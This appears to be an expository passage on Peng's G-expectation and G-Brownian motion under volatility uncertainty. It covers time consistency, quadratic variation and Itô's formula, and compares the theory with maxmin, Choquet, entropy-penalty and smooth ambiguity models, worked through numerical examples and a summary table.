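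$$\psi_n=\varphi,\qquad \psi_{k-1}(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\psi_k(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},\sqrt{t_k-t_{k-1}}\,X)\big].$$

After $n$ rounds no variable is left. The number $\psi_0$ is the G-expectation of the payoff, for which we keep the symbol $\hat{\mathbb E}$.

The payoff $B_1(B_2-B_1)^2$ is the first day's movement times the square of the second day's. With the first movement fixed at $x$, the G-expectation over the second day is $x+3x^+$, as with the coin payoff $XY^2$. The $x$ term then contributes nothing over the first day, because that day's movement has mean zero at every allowed volatility. The G-expectation of the payoff is therefore $3\,\hat{\mathbb E}[X^+]\approx2.39$.

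The same payoff could also be written to include a time it does not depend on, such as noon on the second day. The answer stays the same because two independent half-day movements add up to a variable with the distribution of a full day's movement, a property called stability. Coin steps lack this property, so with them the answer could change.

Under this sublinear expectation, the process $B$ is a G-Brownian motion. It starts at 0. Each increment $B_{t+s}-B_t$ is G-normal with variance between $s$ and $4s$, and is independent from the values of $B$ at any finite number of times up to $t$. When the two volatility bounds are equal, $B$ is an ordinary Brownian motion.

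Peng also shows that we don't have to assume the movements are G-normal. A process that starts at 0 is a G-Brownian motion if its movements have mean zero, are independent of the past and have the same distribution over periods of equal length, and if $\hat{\mathbb E}[|B_t|^3]/t$ tends to 0 with $t$. This limit condition excludes jumps. For example, if a path jumps up or down by 1 at random moments, on average twice a day, the average of $|B_t|^3$ is about $2t$ for small $t$ in days, so the ratio stays near 2.

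Averages and maxima depend on the process at infinitely many times. To include them, Peng completes the space of payoffs that depend on finitely many times. He takes $\hat{\mathbb E}[|U-V|]$ as the distance between payoffs $U$ and $V$, and adds a limit for every sequence whose members eventually all come arbitrarily close to each other. The average position over a day, $\int_0^1B_t\,dt$, is such a limit. Approximating it by the average of $n$ equally spaced positions gives an error of at most $1.07/\sqrt n$, about 0.011 for 10,000 positions. The upper expectation extends to the limits because $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$ and $\hat{\mathbb E}[V]$ never differ by more than $\hat{\mathbb E}[|U-V|]$. The completed space is called $L^1_G$.

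### Evaluating in two stages

Stopping the backward calculation at time $t$ gives a function of the path up to $t$, called the conditional G-expectation $\hat{\mathbb E}_t[U]$. It is the reserve that someone who owes $U$ needs at time $t$, given that path. In the example, $\hat{\mathbb E}_1[B_1(B_2-B_1)^2]=B_1+3B_1^+$ and $\hat{\mathbb E}_1[B_2^2]=B_1^2+4$.

The G-expectation is dynamically consistent, a property usually called time consistency in this setting:

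$$\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat{\mathbb E}_t[U]\big]=\hat{\mathbb E}[U].$$

For a payoff that depends on finitely many times, the left side runs the backward calculation down to time $t$, pauses, and resumes from the function it has reached. The right side runs the same steps without the pause. If $t$ is not among the payoff's own times, we can insert it, which by stability changes nothing. For payoffs in the completed space, start from $|\hat{\mathbb E}_t[U]-\hat{\mathbb E}_t[V]|\le\hat{\mathbb E}_t[|U-V|]$. Taking upper expectations and using the identity for finitely many times gives

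$$\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\,|\hat{\mathbb E}_t[U]-\hat{\mathbb E}_t[V]|\,\big]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[|U-V|].$$

Payoffs that are close together therefore have conditional values that are close together, and the identity survives the passage to the limit.

In *Dynamic indifference pricing via the G-expectation*, Lin (2018) uses the G-expectation to model a person who ranks payoffs by their lowest average utility. If one payoff is certain to rank at least as high as another tomorrow, it ranks at least as high today. This person's buying and selling prices for an uncertain payoff are consistent over time in the same way.

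### Switching laws midway

Economists had studied the same requirement for sets of laws. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), consider a person who holds a set of laws, updates each one by ordinary conditioning as news arrives, and judges by whichever law gives the worst result. They call the set rectangular if, whenever it contains the laws $P$ and $Q$, it also contains the law that follows $P$ up to some date and then continues with the conditional probabilities of $Q$. The law that takes over may depend on what has happened by that date.

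When the set of laws is rectangular, evaluating in two stages gives the same number as a single evaluation over the whole set. The two-stage evaluation picks a worst continuation for each possible situation at the switching date, then a worst law for the time before it. Because the set is rectangular, this combination is itself one of the laws, so the single evaluation cannot give a smaller number. It cannot give a larger one either, because the average under any law is the average of its conditional averages at the switching date, and none of these exceeds the average under the worst continuation from the same situation.

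The laws with adapted volatility between 1 and 2 pass the test, because a volatility that follows one rule until noon and then switches to one of several others, depending on what happened in the morning, is still adapted and within the bounds.

The laws with constant volatility fail it, because a volatility of 1 today and 2 tomorrow is not constant. Suppose someone owes the payoff $B_1(B_2-B_1)^2$, is sure that the volatility is constant, and sees the position only at the end of each day. The payoff averages $0\cdot\sigma^2=0$ under every constant $\sigma$, so they set aside nothing today. At the end of the first day, any position $B_1=x$ is still compatible with every $\sigma$ in the range, so the highest average payoff given $x$ is $x+3x^+$, and they need to reserve that amount. The highest average of this reserve over the constant volatilities is 2.39. They would therefore refuse today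 to commit to settling the debt for $x+3x^+$ tomorrow, even though they would accept that settlement tomorrow whatever $x$ turns out to be.

The conflict does not arise for someone who watches the path continuously, because the squared movements over even a very short period reveal a constant volatility exactly. Anyone else who wants consistency has to make the set rectangular by admitting reactive volatilities, which they may not believe in, and this raises the reserve from 0 to 2.39.

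### The accumulated squared movement

Suppose a trader holds $\xi_j$ shares between $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$, where $\xi_j$ may depend on the path up to $t_j$. The total gain is $\sum_j\xi_j(B_{t_{j+1}}-B_{t_j})$. Given the past, each term is a known multiple of a mean-free movement, so the total is mean-free too. For a single variable, adding a fixed multiple of a mean-free quantity left every upper expectation unchanged. Over time the multiple may vary, as long as it depends only on the past. Peng defines the Itô integral $\int\eta_t\,dB_t$ through such sums and extends it to holdings that change continuously. The extension rests on the bound

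$$\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\Big(\int_0^T\eta_t\,dB_t\Big)^2\Big]\le4\,\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\int_0^T\eta_t^2\,dt\Big].$$

Now cut the period from 0 to $t$ into short steps and apply $b^2-a^2=2a(b-a)+(b-a)^2$ to each of them:

$$B_t^2=2\sum_jB_{t_j}(B_{t_{j+1}}-B_{t_j})+\sum_j(B_{t_{j+1}}-B_{t_j})^2 .$$

As the steps shrink, the first sum converges to an Itô integral, so the sum of squares must converge as well. Its limit is the quadratic variation

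$$\langle B\rangle_t=B_t^2-2\int_0^tB_s\,dB_s .$$

With $n$ equal steps over one unit of time, the root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{32/n}$ under every law, or about 0.057 for 10,000 steps.

For an ordinary Brownian motion with volatility $\sigma$, the quadratic variation is $\sigma^2t$ with certainty. For a G-Brownian motion it is uncertain, and it has a maximal distribution:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(\langle B\rangle_t)]=\max_{1\le v\le4}\varphi(vt).$$

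Peng derives this from a first-order differential equation, but the law of large numbers gives a shorter proof. Split one unit of time into $n$ parts. Over each part, $\langle B\rangle$ grows by an independent copy of $\langle B\rangle_{1/n}$. A G-Brownian motion over a time $1/n$ is a scaled copy of one over a full unit, so $n\langle B\rangle_{1/n}$ has the same distribution as $\langle B\rangle_1$. So $\langle B\rangle_1$ has the same distribution as the average of $n$ independent copies of itself, for every $n$. As $n$ grows, such an average approaches a maximal distribution between the lower and upper expectations of $\langle B\rangle_1$. These are 1 and 4, because $\langle B\rangle_1$ differs from $B_1^2$ only by a mean-free integral.

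So we know that $\langle B\rangle_1$ lies between 1 and 4, but not how probable the values in that range are. Averaging does not remove this uncertainty. For example, *Generalized Wishart Processes under Nonlinear Expectation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) studies large symmetric matrices whose entries are G-Brownian motions that share one uncertain volatility. With a constant volatility of 1, a histogram of the eigenvalues at time 1 approaches a semicircle between $-2$ and 2 as the matrix grows. If the volatility is known only to lie between 1 and 2, the limit is still a semicircle, but its half-width is $2\sqrt{\langle B\rangle_1}$, which can be anything from 2 to 4.

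### A fair game whose negative is not fair

In ordinary probability a martingale is a fair game: given the past, its expected future value is its present value. The counterpart here is a process $M$ with $\hat{\mathbb E}_s[M_t]=M_s$ for all $s\le t$. Take $M_t=\langle B\rangle_t-4t$. Given the path up to $s$, the quadratic variation grows by at most $4(t-s)$ afterwards, so

$$\hat{\mathbb E}_s[M_t]=M_s+4(t-s)-4(t-s)=M_s .$$

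For the negative, the lowest growth counts:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}_s[-M_t]=-M_s+4(t-s)-(t-s)=-M_s+3(t-s).$$

At time 1 the upper expectation of $4-\langle B\rangle_1$ is therefore 3, although that of $\langle B\rangle_1-4$ is 0.

The process $M_t = \langle B\rangle_t - 4t$ never rises, because $\langle B\rangle$ gains at most 4 per unit of time. An ordinary martingale that never rises must be constant. $M$ can fall and still be a $G$-martingale, because only the highest of its average changes under the allowed laws has to be zero. It stays at zero if the volatility is always 2, but falls to $-3$ by time 1 if the volatility is always 1. Someone who must pay $M_1$ therefore needs no reserve, while someone who must pay $-M_1$ needs a reserve of 3. The process $B$ and its Itô integrals are $G$-martingales, and so are their negatives.

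### Itô's formula

Itô's formula describes how a smooth function of the position changes over time. For a function $\Phi$ whose second derivative grows no faster than some power,

$$\Phi(B_t)=\Phi(0)+\int_0^t\Phi'(B_s)\,dB_s+\frac12\int_0^t\Phi''(B_s)\,d\langle B\rangle_s .$$

The proof applies Taylor's formula to each short step and adds up the results. The only change from the classical formula is that the squared steps add up to $\langle B\rangle$ instead of a known multiple of time.

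For the cube, the formula gives $B_1^3=3\int_0^1B_s^2\,dB_s+3\int_0^1B_s\,d\langle B\rangle_s$. The first integral has mean zero, so the upper third moment of 3.995 comes entirely from the second, whose upper expectation is 1.33 before multiplying by 3. The skew therefore arises when variance builds up faster while $B$ is positive than while it is negative. Under constant volatility, the second integral also has mean zero.

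Now apply the formula to the solution $u$ of the G-heat equation along the path. For a test function $\varphi$,

$$\varphi(B_1)=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(B_1)]+\int_0^1\partial_xu(1-t,B_t)\,dB_t-K,$$

$$K=\int_0^1G(\partial_{xx}u)\,dt-\frac12\int_0^1\partial_{xx}u\;d\langle B\rangle_t .$$

The term $K$ is never negative, since $G(a)$ is the highest value of $\tfrac12\sigma^2a$ over the range. The reserve plus the trading gains therefore always covers the payoff with a surplus of $K$, which is the idea behind superhedging. For $\varphi(x)=x^2$ the surplus is $4-\langle B\rangle_1$, the amount by which the variance fell short of the worst case.

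### No reference law

Probabilists usually fix one law and ignore events to which it gives probability zero. An uncertain volatility rules this out.

Laws with different constant volatilities are mutually singular, so each gives probability zero to the paths that the other produces. If the variance could only be 1 or 4, an equal mixture of the two laws would still serve as a reference, because it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under either. With every $v$ between 1 and 4 allowed, a reference law would have to give positive probability to each of the uncountably many disjoint events $\langle B\rangle_1=v$. No law can do that, because at most ten disjoint events can have probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have probability 0.01 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. In his 2007 notes, Peng compares the theory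 to intrinsic geometry, because it cannot rest on a probability space given in advance.

A statement holds "almost surely" if it has probability one under a single law. For a set of laws, Denis and colleagues replace this with "quasi-surely", a term from capacity theory. A set of paths is polar if every law being considered gives it probability zero, and a statement holds quasi-surely if it holds outside a polar set. For example, if volatility can vary between 1 and 2, the quadratic variation at time 1 lies between 1 and 4 quasi-surely. It equals 4 almost surely under constant volatility 2, but not quasi-surely.

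The new notion requires one exceptional set for all the laws. If a statement fails only on a negligible set of paths under each law separately, these sets may differ from law to law, and there are too many laws to be sure that their union is negligible. Completing the space under $\hat{\mathbb E}$ provides a single set, since Denis and colleagues prove that any sequence that converges in this distance has a subsequence that converges outside one polar set. They also extend Andrei Kolmogorov's classical criterion for the continuity of paths. For a G-Brownian motion it implies that, quasi-surely, the movement over a short time $h$ is at most a constant times $h^\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ below ½, as for ordinary Brownian motion.

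### The set of laws behind the G-expectation

The construction of the G-expectation mentions no laws. The theorem of Denis and colleagues identifies them:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[U]=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P[U]\qquad\text{for every }U\text{ in }L^1_G .$$

The set $\mathcal P$ consists of the laws of all paths $\int_0^t\sigma_s\,dW_s$, where $W$ is an ordinary Brownian motion and $\sigma$ is an adapted volatility between 1 and 2, together with all limits of sequences of these laws. For payoffs that depend only on the position at one time, this construction gives the control representation of $X$.

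In the proof, Denis and colleagues take two volatilities for the period after time $t$ and define a third that follows whichever has the higher conditional average, given what has happened by $t$. This third volatility is adapted, so it belongs to the set. The highest average over the whole period can therefore be calculated backward, stage by stage. Within each stage the highest average solves the G-heat equation, which has only one solution, so this calculation agrees with the one that defines the G-expectation.

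The set $\mathcal P$ is weakly compact, meaning that every sequence of its laws has a subsequence that converges to a law in $\mathcal P$, in the sense that the average of every bounded continuous payoff converges. This holds because the average of $|B_t-B_s|^4$ is at most $48(t-s)^2$ under every law in $\mathcal P$, which limits how much the paths can oscillate. Because $\mathcal P$ is compact, the formula has a maximum, so for each payoff in $L^1_G$ some law attains the G-expectation.

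The conditional G-expectation has a similar description. Lin states that, under any one of the laws, $\hat{\mathbb E}_t[U]$ is the highest conditional average of $U$ over the laws whose volatility matches that law's up to time $t$. The laws being compared therefore differ only in their volatility after $t$.

### Payoffs outside the domain

Denis and colleagues prove that a payoff $U$ belongs to $L^1_G$ exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is that the upper expectation of $|U|$, counted only where $|U|$ exceeds $n$, tends to 0 as $n$ grows. They show by example that this can fail even when the upper expectation of $|U|$ is finite. Suppose the $k$-th law gives $U$ the value $k$ with probability $1/k$ and otherwise the value 1. The upper expectation is 2, but the part above any cut-off still has upper expectation 1.

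The second condition is that the payoff be quasi-continuous. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be an open set of paths with upper probability below $\varepsilon$ outside which the payoff varies continuously with the path. (A payoff may first be changed on a polar set.)

The payoff of 1 if $B_1$ exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise, satisfies the condition when the lowest volatility is positive. The payoff jumps only at $B_1=3$, and the upper probability of ending within a small distance of 3 shrinks to zero with the distance. If the volatility could drop to 0, the path could stop on reaching 3, and the payoff would fail the condition. When the lowest volatility is positive, Zhao and Zhao (2026) prove in *The Existence of Invariant Sublinear Expectations for G-SDEs* that the representation as a highest average extends to every bounded measurable test function of the position.

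A contract that pays 1 if the quadratic variation over the day exceeds 2 falls outside the domain $L^1_G$, even with volatility between 1 and 2. As $v$ decreases to 2, the laws with constant variance $v$ converge to the law with variance 2. The contract pays 1 with certainty under each of these laws but nothing under the limit, whereas the average of a payoff in $L^1_G$ would converge to its average under the limit. We can still take the highest average over $\mathcal P$, which is 1, but the proof of time consistency does not cover this payoff. Only continuous functions of the quadratic variation qualify, because each value in its range is certain under some law in $\mathcal P$. This restriction matters in practice because contracts on realised variance exist in financial markets.

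### Approximation in discrete time

In *Weak Approximation of G-Expectations* (2012), Yan Dolinsky, Marcel Nutz and Mete Soner extend the central limit theorem from the end point of a path to the whole path. They let the path move in $n$ steps, each with mean zero given the past and a variance from the allowed range, and take the highest average payoff over all such probability laws. As $n$ grows, this value converges to the G-expectation if the payoff depends continuously on the path and does not grow too fast.

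With one coin step of size 1 to 2 per day, the upper expectation of $B_1(B_2-B_1)^2$ is 3, the value found earlier for $XY^2$. With more, smaller steps per day it converges to 2.394. It is 2.12 with two steps, 2.60 with three, 2.25 with four and 2.388 with a hundred.

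## Comparison with other models of Knightian uncertainty

Economists, statisticians and philosophers had several ways of reasoning without a known probability distribution before Peng introduced the G-normal distribution, and more have appeared since. We can compare them by calculating three numbers under each for a quantity $X$ whose volatility lies between 1 and 2: the highest probability that $X$ is above 0, and the highest averages of $X^2$ and $X^3$. The G-normal distribution gives 2/3, 4 and 3.995.

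The set of normal laws with a fixed but unknown volatility gives 1/2, 4 and 0, the same as the semi-G-normal variable, because the set leaves out the reactive volatilities that can make $X$ asymmetric.

### One law

A Bayesian expresses ignorance of the volatility as a prior, a probability law over its possible values. If the volatility is equally likely to be 1 or 2, $X$ has the mixed law from the opening section, and the three numbers are 1/2, 2.5 and 0. Because $X$ then has a single law, its highest average square is just its average square, which the lower volatility brings below 4.

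A single law need not be symmetric. In the stochastic volatility models of finance, the modeller specifies how the volatility changes at random, and it may depend on the price. For example, if the volatility is 2 whenever the position is above zero and 1 whenever it is below, then $X$ is positive with probability 1/3, and the averages of $X^2$ and $X^3$ are 2 and 3.19. The upper values under the G-normal distribution are 2/3, 4 and 3.995, and no single law with volatility between 1 and 2 gives all three. The average of $X^2$ reaches 4 only if the volatility is 2 throughout, and $X$ then has the law $N(0,4)$, under which the other two numbers are 1/2 and 0.

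Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, object that such a model requires complete confidence in one set of dynamics. Suppose two econometricians propose models that fit the data about equally well but imply different option prices. An investor could give each model a probability of one half, but she has little reason to be certain that either is true, since many models in between might fit just as well. Epstein and Ji instead use the two models' volatilities, at each moment and after each history, as the ends of a range, and allow every volatility process that stays within it. If the models give today's volatility as 1.2 and 1.8, today's range is 1.2 to 1.8. When the models agree, the range shrinks to a point.

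### The worst law in a set

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the use of a set of laws from assumptions about choice. The central axiom of the ordinary theory, in which a person maximises average utility under one law, is independence: mixing each of two prospects with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third prospect is a sure thing. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a person who is indifferent between two prospects likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

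For example, someone who values a contract at its lowest average payment would value contracts paying $X^2$ and $5-X^2$ at 1 each, the first because the volatility might be 1 and the second because it might be 2. She would prefer a contract that pays half of each, because it always pays 2.5. Under the even prior, all three contracts have an average payment of 2.5, so combining the first two gains nothing.

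Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies their axioms exactly when she ranks prospects by their lowest average utility over some closed and convex set of laws, which need only be finitely additive. The set is unique unless she is indifferent between all prospects. If utility is linear in money, the lowest average is the lower expectation $-\hat{\mathbb E}[-U]$. The functional they construct in their proof therefore has Peng's four properties, except that it is superadditive instead of subadditive.

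The axioms of this theory, which economists call maxmin expected utility, don't determine which laws belong to the set. The normal laws with volatility between 1 and 2, together with the mixtures that make the set convex, are as acceptable as the laws of a G-normal variable. The theory can therefore represent a quantity with mean zero and uncertain volatility without a reference law. But it leaves open whether the reserve for the cube should be 0, from the normal laws and their mixtures, or 3.995, from the G-normal laws.

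Epstein and Ji (2011), in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, fill the set with the laws of all processes whose volatility stays within the range. For a fixed range from 1 to 2 and no drift, the three numbers are then those of the G-normal distribution. Their rigorous construction contains Peng's G-Brownian motion essentially as a special case. It also allows the range to depend on the past and the drift to be uncertain. A modeller can link drift and volatility, so that a higher drift always comes with a higher variance.

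One of their examples is a straddle, a contract that pays the distance between a price and a fixed level, so that its holder gains from large movements in either direction. For the payoff $|X-1|$, a cautious holder assumes volatility 1 and values the contract at 1.17. A cautious seller assumes volatility 2 and needs a reserve of 1.79. (The formula that Epstein and Ji print for such cases has the variance where the volatility belongs, the same slip as in Peng's book.)

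Updating is harder in this model than in ordinary probability. One law may give probability zero to a path that another allows, so conditional probabilities after that path are undefined under the first law. Epstein and Ji avoid this problem by requiring every hypothesis to specify a volatility after every possible path, including paths that the hypothesis rules out. They compare this to game theory, where a complete description of a player's beliefs covers positions that nobody expects to reach.

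Walley's lower previsions can start from much less information. A person states prices for a few payoffs, and a procedure that Walley called natural extension works out what these prices imply for all others. Suppose she states only that $X$ has mean zero and a variance between 1 and 4. If we extend Walley's theory to unbounded payoffs, each upper value is the highest average over all laws with these properties. The upper probability of a gain is then 1, the upper variance is 4 and the upper third moment is infinite. For example, a gain of 0.10 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 9.95 with probability 0.01 has mean zero and variance 1 but is positive 99 times out of 100. Reversing the signs gives a third moment of 9.85, and making the large outcome rarer and larger, with the variance still 1, raises it without limit.

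Walley's theory can represent the G-normal upper expectation equally well, since the axioms are the same. The gap between the two sets of numbers measures what the G-normal model assumes beyond a mean and a variance range. The model assumes that $X$ builds up through many small movements, each with a volatility inside the range, so it excludes a single rare loss of 9.95.

### Laws that agree on what is possible

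Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, had earlier adapted maxmin utility to continuous time. They start with a reference law under which the path is an ordinary Brownian motion, and admit only laws that assign probability zero to the same events. By Girsanov's theorem, such laws can differ from the reference law only in the drift. In their example of $\kappa$-ignorance, the drift may depend on the past and take any value between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The highest expected value under these laws is Peng's g-expectation with $g(z)=\kappa|z|$.

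Epstein and Ji explain the limitation with a sequence of urns. Each draw moves the path up by $\sqrt h$ if the ball is red and down by $\sqrt h$ if it is green, where $h$ is the time between draws. The share of red balls lies within $\tfrac12\kappa\sqrt h$ of one half. With $\kappa=1$ and 10,000 draws per unit of time, the share is between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. The mean of the sum over one unit of time can then be anything from −1 to 1, but the variances of the individual steps, given the past, still add up to between 0.9999 and 1, so the volatility barely changes.

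Suppose the volatility is fixed at 1.5 and the drift lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, with $\kappa=0.5$. The highest probability that $X$ is above 0 is 0.63 and the highest average cube is 3.5, both from a constant upward drift of 0.5. The highest average square is 3.18, from a drift that always pushes the path away from zero. But $X$ no longer has mean zero under every law, since its upper expectation is 0.5. It does so only if $\kappa=0$, which leaves a single law with an average square of 2.25.

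Chen and Epstein instead wanted to explain why shares have earned far more than safe bonds over long periods, which risk alone explains only if investors are implausibly averse to it. In one of their examples, the premium for risk grows with the square of consumption's volatility, while the premium for ambiguity grows in proportion to that volatility. Halving the volatility therefore cuts the risk premium to a quarter but the ambiguity premium only to a half, so ambiguity can matter even when risks are small.

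Vorbrink (2010), in *Financial Markets with Volatility Uncertainty*, objects on economic grounds that the reference law gives the decision-maker perfect knowledge of which events are certain. He cites the troubles of Greek government bonds at the time as evidence that people lack this knowledge. If the reference law has volatility 1.5, as in the example, everyone would have to be certain that the quadratic variation over one unit of time is 2.25.

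A model with a reference law can still allow uncertain volatility. Epstein and Ji point out that the volatility can follow its own random process with an uncertain drift. Suppose one Brownian motion moves the price, and an independent one determines the volatility through a function with values between 1 and 2. If only the drift of the second is uncertain, $X$ remains mean-free. As $\kappa$ grows, that drift can hold the volatility closer to any chosen level, so the three numbers approach those of the G-normal distribution. The reference law then matters less for the reserves than for statements about whole paths, such as the claim that the quadratic variation is exactly 4. Epstein and Ji object that the modeller must now know the volatility of the volatility, and they doubt that the evidence for it is any better.

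Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two economists who drew on the engineering theory of robust control, also begin with one approximating law $P$. They allow other laws at a cost proportional to relative entropy, which measures how easily data would distinguish the other law from $P$. With a penalty $\theta$ per unit of entropy $H$, the reserve for a payoff is

$$\sup_Q\big\{E_Q[U]-\theta\,H(Q\,|\,P)\big\}=\theta\log E_P\big[e^{U/\theta}\big].$$

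Let $P$ be the law of a Brownian motion with volatility 1.5, and set $\theta=6.22$ so that the reserve for $X^2$ is 4. The reserve for a payment of 1 if $X$ is above 0 is 0.52. The reserve for $X^3$ is infinite, because $e^{x^3/\theta}$ grows faster than the normal density falls. The reserve for $X$ itself is 0.18, so $X$ is not mean-free.

The reserve for $X^2$ is the same as for a G-normal variable, but it comes entirely from uncertain drift. The entropy of volatility 1 relative to volatility 1.5 is 0.128 for a single observation, 12.8 for 100 observations within the same period, and 1,277 for 10,000. For a continuous path it is infinite, so no model with a different volatility has a finite penalty.

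Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, combine a set of explicit models with the concern that each is somewhat wrong. They warn that enlarging the set until it is rectangular, the condition for consistent evaluation over time, can make the decision problem degenerate. This can happen when the set is defined by a limit on average entropy over the whole period. A law can concentrate its whole departure from $P$ after one unlikely event, and the less likely the event, the larger the drift the limit allows. A rectangular set must also contain a law that does this after every event, so the drift is no longer limited. A volatility range doesn't have this problem, because it applies separately at each moment.

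### Integrating upper probabilities

David Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) replaces the probability law with a capacity, which need not add up over exclusive events, and averages payoffs with the Choquet integral. For a payoff $U$ that can be negative, the integral is

$$C(U)=\int_0^\infty c(U\ge t)\,dt-\int_{-\infty}^0\big(1-c(U\ge t)\big)\,dt .$$

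Let us insert the upper probabilities of the G-normal variable. For $t\ge0$, the upper probability of $X\ge t$ is $\tfrac43\Phi(-t/2)$, so the first integral is

$$\frac43\int_0^\infty\Phi\Big(-\frac t2\Big)dt=\frac43\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx1.06 .$$

This is also the Choquet integral of the positive part of $X$, which has an upper expectation of only 0.80. For $t<0$, the quantity $1-c(X\ge t)$ is the lowest probability of $X<t$, which is $\tfrac23\Phi(t)$, and the second integral is about 0.27. So $C(X)\approx1.06-0.27=0.80$, and $C(-X)$ is the same by symmetry. Someone who followed this rule would set aside 0.80 against either side of a fair bet.

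The Choquet integral exceeds the upper expectation because it uses a separate worst-case law for each threshold. The excess is larger for $X^3$, whose Choquet integral is 7.98, about twice the upper expectation. The integral for $X^2$ has no closed formula, but bounds on the two-sided upper probabilities place it between 4.8 and 5.3.

No other capacity would do better. Suppose the Choquet integral is sublinear, and so the highest average over some set of laws. Adding the integrals of $X$ and $-X$ gives

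$$C(X)+C(-X)=\int_{-\infty}^\infty\big[c(X\ge t)+c(X\le t)-1\big]\,dt .$$

The bracket is never negative, because at least one of the events $X\ge t$ and $X\le t$ always happens. If $X$ is mean-free, the left side is 0, so the bracket must be 0 for almost every $t$. Under each law in the set, the probabilities of the two events add up to at least 1, and neither can exceed its upper probability. Both must therefore equal their upper probabilities, so $X$ has the same distribution under every law. This holds for any sublinear Choquet integral, so a mean-free variable cannot have uncertain volatility under one.

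Chen, Chen and Davison (2005), in *Choquet Expectation and Peng's g-Expectation*, prove a similar result for uncertain drift, that a g-expectation is a Choquet integral only if it is linear. The Choquet integral of the sum of two payoffs equals the sum of their integrals if the payoffs never move in opposite directions. Two such payoffs are one that is 1 when the path ends above 1, and another that is 1 when it ends between 1 and 2. The worst drift for the first always points upwards, but the worst drift for the second points downwards once the path is high, so no drift is the worst for both. Chen and colleagues add that conditional values are difficult to define for Choquet integrals, which makes it harder to revalue a contract as time passes.

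### A prior over the laws

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, keep the set of laws and the Bayesian prior. A person computes the average utility of a prospect under each law, applies an increasing function $\phi$ to each result, and averages over the laws with her prior. If $\phi$ is linear, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If it is concave, she dislikes prospects whose average utility depends strongly on which law is true.

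Suppose that utility is linear in money, that $\phi(x)=-\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha x}$, and that volatilities 1 and 2 have equal chances. With $E_\sigma$ for the average under $N(0,\sigma^2)$, the reserve for a payoff $U$ is

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\tfrac12\,e^{\alpha E_1[U]}+\tfrac12\,e^{\alpha E_2[U]}\Big).$$

For $X^2$ this value is close to 2.5 when $\alpha$ is small, equals 3.36 at $\alpha=1$, and approaches 4 as $\alpha$ grows. Maxmin utility is the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion. The other two numbers are 1/2 and 0 at every $\alpha$, because they are the same under both laws. $X$ has mean zero under each law. A prior that also covered reactive volatilities could make the value for $X^3$ positive too.

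The reserve doesn't satisfy positive homogeneity. At $\alpha=1$, the reserve for a debt of $2X^2$ is 7.31, more than twice the 3.36 for $X^2$. The model also requires a prior over the laws, and averaging the laws with that prior produces a single law that can serve as a reference.

The following table collects the highest values under all these models.

| Model | Probability of $X>0$ | $X$ | $X^2$ | $X^3$ | Reference law |
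|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-normal, volatility 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 | 3.995 | none |
| Normal laws, constant volatility 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 0 | none |
| Only the mean and the variance range known | 1 | 0 | 4 | infinite | none |
| Even prior on volatilities 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | the law itself |
| Stochastic volatility, 2 above zero and 1 below | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 3.19 | the law itself |
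| Smooth model, even prior, $\alpha=1$ | 0.50 | 0 | 3.36 | 0 | the averaged law |
| Drift within 0.5 of zero, volatility 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.18 | 3.50 | needed |
| Entropy penalty around volatility 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 4 | infinite | needed |
| Choquet integral of G-normal upper probabilities | 0.67 | 0.80 | 4.8 to 5.3 | 7.98 | none |

The column for $X$ shows which models can represent an uncertain volatility when the mean is known to be zero. In the two rows with a single law, the mean is zero but the law of the volatility is known.

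### Belief or caution?

A reserve of 4 for $X^2$ may reflect what someone believes about the volatility or how much she fears being wrong. Klibanoff and colleagues argue that in the maxmin model the set of laws "represents beliefs intertwined with ambiguity attitude in an inseparable way". One investor might think the variance lies between 1 and 4 and prepare only for the worst. Another might think it lies between 0.625 and 4.375, and give the worst end 90 per cent of the weight and the best end 10 per cent. Both would set aside 4 if they owed $X^2$ and count on 1 if they were to receive it, so we can't infer their beliefs from their prices for this contract alone.

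The difference matters for questions such as how a price would change if people became more cautious while their information stayed the same. Enlarging the set of laws could represent either more caution or less information. We can treat the set as pure belief, but then everyone in the model has the same extreme attitude. In the smooth model, the prior and the laws represent the information and $\phi$ represents the attitude, so we can vary either alone. Epstein disputed this separation in 2010 with thought experiments modelled on Ellsberg's urns. The reply *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* argues that the experiments pose no difficulty for the smooth model and show some of its strengths over maxmin utility.

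Nehring (2016) is more sceptical. He argues that a representation theorem, such as that of Gilboa and Schmeidler, redescribes a class of behaviour in compact form, and that formal inference from behaviour alone cannot establish the beliefs behind it. Epstein and Ji similarly offer their set of laws as a way to describe choices "as if" they came from it, and not necessarily as an account of anyone's thinking.

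*Objective and Subjective Rationality* proposes using one set of laws for two comparisons. It is objectively rational to choose one prospect over another if its average utility is at least as high under every law in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest average utility across the set is at least as high. In the running example, a contract that pays $X^2$ is objectively at least as good as 0.5 in cash, since its average is never below 1. Against 2.5 in cash, the laws disagree, so the objective comparison does not rank the two. The subjective comparison favours the cash, because the contract's lowest average is 1, which is less than 2.5.

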